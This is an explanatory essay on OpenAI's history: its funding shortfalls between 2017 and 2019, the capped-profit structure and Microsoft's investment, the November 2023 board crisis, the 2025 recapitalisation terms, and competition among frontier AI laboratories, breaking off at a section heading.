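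The trigger for OpenAI to step aside became almost impossible to apply in September. On 3 September 2026 Brockman ended the launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. According to the newsletter, OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, its test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is the closest thing it has to a measure of AGI as the Charter defines it. If Brockman is right, OpenAI reached AGI without stepping aside for anyone; otherwise, a competitor may still come close first, and OpenAI has no agreed way of noticing.

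### Laboratories that came out of OpenAI

OpenAI may have affected the number of competitors most through the people who left it. Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. All four are investor-funded companies, though Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

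Anthropic has grown the most. Desmarais puts its value in April 2026 at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, by September Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering, and xAI had raised $20 billion in a single round.

Amodei's reason for founding a new laboratory is much like Altman's in 2015. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, so careful people should build it. Altman had wanted somebody other than Google to build it first. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can reason this way, and each laboratory founded for this reason adds a competitor that the next founder may distrust. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the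 split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models.

There are somewhere between two and a dozen frontier laboratories in late 2026, depending on the definition. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts only Anthropic and OpenAI and thinks the others will struggle to catch up. Most lists add Google DeepMind. A definition that includes companies up to about six months behind the leaders would add Moonshot, Amazon and probably several more Chinese and American companies.

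### Where concentration fell and where it did not

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration by counting business ties. The researchers collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract every sale, investment, partnership or similar link between organisations. A company's share is the fraction of all these ties that involve it.

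The last column of the table shows how far a few companies dominate, expressed as the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration. It is calculated by squaring every company's share, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Four companies with a quarter each have a total of 0.25, which gives four. If one company had 70% and three had 10% each, the total would be 0.52, which gives about two.

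| Ties between companies that concern | Companies | Share of the best-connected 10% | Equal companies with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83 |
| Everything | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |

Chips and computing are the most concentrated part of the industry. Cen and colleagues also sorted organisations into clusters that deal mostly with one another, and counted each organisation's ties outside its own cluster. For models, OpenAI has 213 such ties, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. These totals are fairly close, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed when Google bought DeepMind. For chips and computing, Nvidia has 165 and AMD is next with 48. New laboratories have reduced the older companies' dominance in models but have done little to reduce concentration in chips.

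Cloud computing is somewhere in between. Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, all much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, are among the companies that mostly supply computing to others and buy little themselves. This suggests that newcomers can enter the market, but it doesn't show how much of it they have. Google has the most ties of any company in the data, and Microsoft has more than OpenAI.

These figures count announcements and news reports, so a minor partnership weighs as much as a contract for billions. The search was in English and began from 36 well-known model developers. Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would look more concentrated. They find that the share held by the top 10% of companies fell in 2023 and has since recovered, and they conclude that concentration is rising. But the number of equal companies also rose, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both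 can happen when hundreds of small companies enter with one or two ties each, because they make the field more unequal without making Google or Nvidia stronger.

The new laboratories grew in clusters with larger companies. OpenAI is grouped with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon became much more important in AI through laboratories whose founders had worried about concentrated power.

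### Several leaders and many owners

In 2016, Musk said he had created OpenAI both to spread the power of AI widely and to keep it out of any one company's control. As of December 2026, roughly only the second has happened, as no single company controls the field but power remains in very few hands.

People who argue that OpenAI broke a monopoly point to Google, which had a large lead in talent and computing in 2015 and now has two younger companies level with it or ahead. Google's researchers invented the transformer, but Google did not offer the public a chatbot like ChatGPT until some months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This fits Arrow's argument that a dominant company has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. It is also good evidence for the objection that a new laboratory speeds up the race to build AI, because ChatGPT made Google hurry.

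"Monopoly" is too strong a word, though, because Google already had large competitors in 2015. One of them might have caught up with Google even without OpenAI, but nobody can know how soon.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) sees an oligopoly of "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for customers and investors. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of the race, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

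Having several suppliers also helps less than it seems to. Marciniak describes how competing models can run on the same clouds and chips. She adds that a customer who has adapted their data, security and staff training to one supplier may find it expensive to leave, and so has much less choice than when they signed up.

Altman now describes the alternatives differently from the founders. In his principles, power will belong either to "a small handful of companies" or to people in general, and he wants to put AGI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he leaves out a third possibility, a field of many competing suppliers. Under his version, OpenAI could supply everyone and still call the result decentralised. Altman also writes that laboratories should not be the only ones to make the key decisions about AI, but using ChatGPT gives people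 no vote on its rules.

Cooperation to slow the race between AI companies may also weaken OpenAI's role as a counterweight to the largest ones. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Its policy chief gave no details. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real, and companies that agree on how fast to develop AI are also no longer much of a check on one another.

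A government could ease this conflict by requiring every laboratory to run the same tests, so that none gains by skipping them and the laboratories don't need to make deals with each other. In the example with two laboratories, a fine of more than $3 billion would be enough to deter skipping. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down, saying that China would get ahead.

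## Why donations ran short and profit was allowed, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's leaders have always said they had to take investors' money. They argue that leading AI research needs billions of dollars' worth of compute, that donors will not give that much, and that investors will if they can earn a return. They also argue that a cap on those returns keeps the laboratory working for everybody. OpenAI has repeated this argument throughout its legal fight with Musk, in which it had an interest in being believed. The founders' emails and private notes from 2016 to 2018, which they did not write for a court, support some steps of the argument much better than others.

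### Why the laboratory wanted more chips

In early 2016 Sutskever thought talented people mattered more than big clusters of computers. He had changed his mind by June 2017, when OpenAI was teaching a program to play the video game Dota 2. He told Musk that 95% of progress now came from running big experiments quickly. Until shortly before then, a large cluster had only let its owner run many experiments side by side, which helped much less, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Then several groups learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive.

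He gave a fuller argument on 12 July, in an email that OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train, and he thought the reason was human psychology. Researchers struggle to keep the whole problem in their heads and improve on the result when training takes longer, and they train a bigger model when it takes less time. Since the training time stays about the same, the size of the cluster determines the size of the model, and therefore which discoveries a laboratory can make. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

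The table applies his rule to the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in training) he thought each laboratory had.

| Laboratory | GPUs | Compute available in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2017 | 600 | 6,000 GPU-days |
| OpenAI, as Sutskever wanted it | 5,000 | 50,000 GPU-days |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 | 150,000 to 200,000 GPU-days |
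| Google Brain, Google's in-house AI team | About 100,000 | 1 million GPU-days |

The last column assumes that one experiment can use a whole cluster without waste, which nobody could do yet. Sutskever mentioned a Facebook paper that described an efficient training run on 256 GPUs, less than half as many as OpenAI already had. Google had recently used about 100 times the usual compute to have software design a neural network, but that was exceptional. In July 2017 he was mostly predicting a future shortage.

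He was right about compute but too optimistic about much else. He expected AI to solve robotics completely within three years, and thought less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually produce AGI. In May 2026 a Microsoft executive testified that his company's total spending on OpenAI would pass $100 billion by the end of June, according to the technology news site GeekWire. That figure includes the cost of running OpenAI's products for customers, so it isn't a fair measure of what the research needed, but even a small part of it would exceed his estimate.

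The increase he asked for in 2017 was modest. He thought 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. At the same price per chip, matching Google Brain would have cost about $270 million. Staff were expensive too. In January 2018, Karpathy wrote that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might by then be spending $500 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford this with a yearly profit of about $20 billion.

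On these figures, keeping up with DeepMind in 2017 would have cost several hundred million dollars a year. The case for billions depended on Sutskever's forecast that spending would have to grow exponentially and on OpenAI's wish to lead the field. A laboratory that only wanted to study AI safety or publish useful methods could have operated on much less.

### What the donors gave

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding in 2015. In March 2024 it wrote that, as a non-profit, it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total is roughly $135 million, about a seventh of the amount announced.

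Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, according to a judge's summary of the largely undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He had posted in 2023 that he gave $100 million. At the trial he agreed that "in strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports. He added that his reputation and ideas also had value, and NPR's Ruwitch (2026) reports that he put his whole contribution at more than $100 million.

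Musk had promised to cover the shortfall, which would have cost him about $900 million. By November 2017 he was complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website hadn't contributed, according to Brockman's private notes, printed at length in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who never even visited the office. He told Brockman that if OpenAI asked donors for $10 billion, they were "going to run to the hills".

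The charity was not about to run out of money, however. In the same notes, Brockman estimated that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and thought more money would not speed it up. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, reported in September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He also mentioned a donor called Holden, apparently Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a charity.

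So donors might have paid for the laboratory that existed in 2018, but probably not for the one its founders had in mind. Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). Vanian's comparison was United Way, a network of charities that raises $4.6 billion a year. But United Way spreads its money over many local causes and has had over a century to build up its donors.

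OpenAI did little to test the premise that donors wouldn't give billions. Brockman and Sutskever decided in November 2017 to try raising money as a non-profit, but by March 2018 Altman was describing a commercial venture to Microsoft. The best evidence for the premise is Musk, who was very rich and thought AI might destroy humanity, yet would not spend his fortune on it. Zilis told Brockman that Musk would not give up on Mars. Brockman wondered in his notes why not, if Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything.

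Relying on one large donor left OpenAI with little financial security. Musk stopped his quarterly payments during the 2017 negotiations, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs.

### Cheap computing, with strings

OpenAI also tried to get computing at a discount. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the draft terms of a three-year deal in which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. In return OpenAI would test three Microsoft software products, "evangelize" them to other researchers, and recommend Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as its preferred provider. Altman would announce the partnership with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a Microsoft event. If OpenAI used less than $10 million of computing, it would have to pay the difference.

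Musk replied that this "actually made me feel nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time, with no contract. Altman had also disliked the promotional terms, which Microsoft had already agreed to drop, but his team wanted some assurance that the machines would be available. Within days Microsoft offered the full discount and asked only for a good-faith effort, with OpenAI alone deciding what that meant. Either side could leave at any time. Musk accepted on condition that Microsoft didn't use the deal in its marketing. He thought that not looking like Microsoft's promoter was worth far more than $50 million.

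A charity with a good reputation could evidently bargain. But the freedom to leave also let Microsoft withdraw the machines at any time, so OpenAI couldn't plan years of work around them. Nadella testified that Microsoft had expected promotional benefits in return for the discount (Quartz, 2026). By March 2018 OpenAI had moved its work from Azure to Google.

### A company under Musk

Musk had doubts about the non-profit by the summer of 2017. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that it had definitely been right early on but might not be right any more. Eight days later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of the year and then become a company that did research and built hardware. It would become a government project at some later date, which he marked with question marks.

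In August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at the one-against-one version of Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders discussed forming a "B-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own 50% to 60% of the shares. He would have the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold one seat each.

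He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But his own rules made that growth doubtful. A new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their four-to-three majority.

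Musk's wealth manager registered the new corporation on 15 September. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they were willing to give up shares and personal control to work with Musk, but that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, they wrote, yet he had shown in the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. The letter described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could do the same.

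They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much, since his reasons kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking of their own financial return in two or three years.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said he would pay nothing more until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

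The objection to one-man control was sound and followed directly from the founders' 2015 complaint about Google. Altman repeated it on the witness stand, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But the founders had other motives. That month Brockman wrote in his private files, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and noted that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both their ability to choose and "the economics". Musk testified that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Each side had some reason to suspect the other of wanting power or money.

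### Coins or cars

By November 2017, Brockman's first choice among the remaining options was a public benefit corporation with suitable controls. His second was a well-funded non-profit, which he preferred to joining Tesla. If neither was possible, he and Sutskever would leave and start something of their own.

Brockman also wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI points out that he wrote this while deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for staying, and that he and Sutskever never accepted them. Even so, in January 2018 Brockman was still assuring Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit, since its "biggest tool" was "the moral high ground". In the same email he reported that the people he'd been speaking to had an appetite for donating and a "very large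 appetite" for investing.

That winter OpenAI planned an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described it as a way of selling compute in advance. OpenAI hoped to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and by its account Musk at first congratulated the others on solving the funding problem. Some safety staff worried about unintended effects. By the end of January Musk had turned against the idea, which he thought would cause "a massive loss of credibility", and the others had lost enthusiasm for it too.

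By then Musk had been pressing for a merger with Tesla, and OpenAI says it was offered a billion-dollar budget from the start. Karpathy argued for the merger on 31 January. He reasoned that Tesla already had factories, cars and computers inside the cars, and that if it could perfect self-driving in two or three years, it would sell enough vehicles to pay for AI research on Google's scale. He thought turning OpenAI into its own business would take a long time and distract it from research, and that investors might push it in the wrong directions.

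OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had also objected in their September letter to making a hardware purchase through Tesla, because its duty to earn shareholders the highest possible return did not fit OpenAI's mission. This was the founders' original argument against companies, and it also applies, less strongly, to the corporation they wanted to set up themselves.

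Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. At a farewell meeting he told the staff to pursue whatever path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on AI at Tesla. Altman testified that Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" manner. Musk kept paying rent for OpenAI until September 2020, but OpenAI had lost the one donor who had promised to cover any shortfall.

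### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a company called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners share in the profits without running the business. The non-profit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and explained that it would need billions of dollars for compute, staff and supercomputers. Five days earlier, Altman had sent Musk a draft with two admissions that are not in the published version. The first was that "we haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit", and the second was that becoming an ordinary for-profit might have meant giving up the mission.

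The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI would negotiate each partner's cap in advance and expected to offer lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the non-profit. Employees also received capped stakes, which mattered for hiring. Brockman had told Musk in 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

The company's main legal duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. The agreements began with a large warning box.

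The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all payouts to investors and employees. Three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. Hoffman was one of the other five, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors. The limits on stakes and voting are a sensible guard against directors enriching themselves, but they don't address the pressure on a director who has no stake but knows that the laboratory will soon need more money from the same investors.

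The trade magazine Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) criticized the arrangement and jokingly suggested calling it "partial inurement", after the rule against paying a charity's earnings to insiders. The term isn't quite legally accurate, since the non-distribution constraint still applied to the non-profit itself. But OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed as a non-profit into the new company, so most of what the donors had paid for was now in a company that could pay out profits.

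It is unclear how much the donors knew. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in March 2018 that he couldn't imagine the donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". He later testified that he had been thinking of Hoffman, who was in fact investing in the new company. Altman sent Musk draft terms in August 2018 and got no reply. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or that the assets had been moved.

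### Does a ceiling of 100 times restrain anyone?

Critics immediately attacked the cap of 100 times the investment. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion, and suggested that 10 or 20 times might have been enough. Musk had testified before the trial that OpenAI broke no agreement as long as it capped profits. When OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of this in court, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is", according to Fortune (2026).

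OpenAI justified the figure by the risk, and riskier investments do need a higher ceiling to break even on average. Suppose an investment either pays the full ceiling or becomes worthless. With a ceiling of 10 times the money invested, an investor breaks even on average only if the chance of success is at least 10%. With a ceiling of 100 times, a 1% chance is enough.

| Ceiling | Where it came up | Most that $10 million can return | Chance of success needed to break even |
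|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | TechCrunch's lower suggestion | $100 million | 10% |
| 20 times | Microsoft's deal, July 2019 | $200 million | 5% |
| 50 times | Altman's idea for corporate investors, March 2018 | $500 million | 2% |
| 100 times | First investors, 2019 | $1 billion | 1% |

An investor who gave OpenAI a 3% chance of success would have accepted a ceiling on returns of 50 times the investment and refused one of 20. But the history suggests that OpenAI could have negotiated a lower ceiling. Zilis reported in March 2018 that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest at 50 times, mainly to get access to the technology. Microsoft accepted 20 times only four months after the announcement, though it also received commercial rights that an ordinary investor would not.

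OpenAI's other answer was that AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff, so nearly all of it would go to the non-profit. An OpenAI representative later testified that the ceiling for the whole partnership was "north of $250 billion". The partners had to receive that much before the non-profit got a share. Two orders of magnitude more would be $25 trillion, which is more than the United States produced in 2019. The non-profit would also receive only profit, which, as Arrow argued, is just part of the value that research creates.

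The ceiling on investors' returns is best understood as insurance against one extreme outcome, in which a single company captures a large part of the world economy. The ceiling would then have kept most of the money out of private hands. In less extreme cases, investors below the ceiling gained from each extra dollar of profit just as ordinary shareholders do, so it could not make them more patient or less keen on a product that was selling well.

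People's reactions therefore depended on whether they believed in AGI. The machine-learning researcher Irpan, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, thought the change made sense for anyone who gave AGI even a 5% chance of arriving soon, since a laboratory without money would have no influence over it. Many of OpenAI's critics understood this argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it. Irpan was fairly relaxed about the new company, but he recorded the question that worried its critics most, which was what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap on returns from 100 times to 1,000 times if it could already turn from a non-profit into a capped-profit company. The announcement had warned that OpenAI might change the structure "as the world changes", and in October 2025 it replaced capped returns with ordinary shares.

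### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in return for up to $20 billion in profits. It would not have donated the same sum, so the investment supports OpenAI's claim that the chance of profit attracts money that charity can't. But the claim needs qualifying, because Nadella testified that other potential investors had passed and that Microsoft's return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reports.

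Microsoft also had reasons to invest that had little to do with its share of the profits. In June 2019, Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the deal. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. Microsoft lacked experienced people, and it needed a customer whose demands on Azure would show it what kind of computers to build. OpenAI had been founded so that someone other than Google would lead in AI, and it appealed to Microsoft for much the same reason.

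The conditions were far stricter than the ones OpenAI had refused in 2016. Microsoft became the only supplier of cloud computing to both the company and the non-profit, and agreed to build them a supercomputer. It also received the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Altman stressed that the $1 billion was cash, not Azure credit, but since OpenAI had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, some of the cash was bound to return to Microsoft.

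OpenAI got what it wanted from the money. Within six months it and Microsoft had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But the money also led to products sooner than planned. In its announcement of March 2019, OpenAI had said that it would concentrate on new technology and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". The journalist Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, recounts that an audience laughed when Altman said AGI itself would work out a business model. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk had left room for income from licences in the meantime, but OpenAI cut that remark before publishing. Four months after the announcement, it licensed a model to Microsoft, and by June 2020 it was selling access to GPT-3.

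The Microsoft deal also affected the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was closer to AGI. Amodei, then at OpenAI, had argued for the promise, and preserving it was his top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a project, according to Tech Brew's description of his notes.

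## Who controls OpenAI: the charity's board, the states and the courts

The charity's board stayed in charge when OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019. Microsoft invested billions in the company without getting a seat on that board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but using it risked losing the company, because the board couldn't make the staff or the investors stay afterwards. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who didn't face that risk, later won more concessions from OpenAI than its own directors had. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises to its donors.

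### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. Three other directors had left that year, reducing the majority from five votes to four.

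On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They told him on a video call minutes beforehand and gave Microsoft little warning. In their statement they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

Microsoft and several investment firms, including Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues. The same day 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Amodei turned down an approach that could have led to a merger with Anthropic.

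Altman was back by 22 November. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. The software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him on the board. Altman and Brockman gave up their own seats, and Altman accepted an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published no written report of the investigation.

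One reading is that the charity did not really control the company. Four directors clearly had the power to dismiss Altman, but people with no vote forced them to reverse the decision within five days. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, who could move to Microsoft, and it ran its models on Microsoft's computers. The employees also owned capped shares in the company, and the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had financial reasons to sign as well as loyalty to Altman.

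Another reading is that the board's power was sound but the directors used it badly. Toner did not give a fuller explanation until May 2024, when she alleged that Altman had kept information from the board about the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had misinformed it about safety procedures. If the directors had published these allegations on the first day, some employees might have hesitated, but it is hard to believe that 97% of them would have changed their minds with the share sale at stake.

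Altman's supporters see his firing as a bad decision that the staff corrected. The law firm's conclusion partly supports this view, but Altman's return had reshaped the board that received the findings, and outsiders cannot check the evidence behind them.

The first two readings are compatible. Only directors could remove directors, so the four could have refused to resign. The charity would then have kept the company, its code and its models, but would probably have lost almost everyone who knew how to improve them. The four were not ready to accept that loss. The board's power over the company amounted to a power to wreck it, which could help prevent a catastrophe but was almost no use against a chief executive who was merely hard to supervise.

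### The plan to let go, and its reversal

Investors also gained contractual leverage over OpenAI in late 2024. It raised $6.6 billion on condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company became a more ordinary business, in which investors could own shares without a cap on profits.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the charity would hire staff to work on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the charity would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The states would also have lost most of their power over the company, because they supervise charities and not companies.

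Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The Charter gives members of the public no right to sue OpenAI, but Jennings, an elected official, can act for them. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

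OpenAI reversed its plan on 5 May 2025 and announced that the charity would keep control. Jennings attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. Both politicians benefit from taking credit, but OpenAI acknowledges nearly a year of talks with them, and either could have challenged the plan in court.

The directors may have had their own reason. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Company founders often hold such rights to keep control.

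### The terms of October 2025

The California Attorney General's office (2025) set out 28 numbered terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025. Delaware published a similar list the next day. In return, both states agreed not to object to the recapitalisation.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a class of stock called Class N. As long as it does, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its ordinary stake. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with an exception related to acquisitions, create other shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation's board can, however, give up the Class N shares.

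Other shareholders can't appoint directors, but by a two-thirds vote they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for everyone else. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need 66.7 of their 74 percentage points, or about 90% of their shares, so Microsoft could block it by also voting no. If later share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, about 83% of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

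On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they have the ordinary balancing duty of directors of a public benefit corporation.

If tests found a dangerous flaw in a model that was ready for release, and fixing it would delay $2 billion of sales, an ordinary company's directors could weigh the sales against the danger. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. They could still argue that the money would pay for research that serves the mission, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. OpenAI has justified raising money in this way since 2019, so the rule is better at stopping directors from considering shareholders' interest in the money than at stopping them from considering the money at all.

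**The power to halt a release.** The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the risks are below OpenAI's own thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives it the right to approve safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he attends the company's board meetings and receives the board's papers. A September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published, defines the committee's powers more fully.

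The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete, and the state can charge the Foundation for the experts it hires to review the notice. The notice requirement doesn't let the state veto a change, so Attorney General Bonta would have to talk OpenAI out of it or find grounds to fight it in court.

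The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and send senior managers to meet California's lawyers every quarter. It must publish the 2018 Charter as the principles it will follow, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

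| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's leaders | The charity's board | Shareholders | The charity's board, though other shareholders can remove some directors |
| What comes first | The mission | At best, a balance of mission and profit | The mission on safety; a balance on the rest |
| Who can stop a release | The charity's board | The company | The charity's safety committee, or the company |
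| Who governs AGI | The charity | The company | The company, subject to the safety committee |
| What the attorneys general can supervise | The charity and, through it, the business | The charity's grants and other charitable work | The charity's use of its powers, and the agreed terms |

### Is this control?

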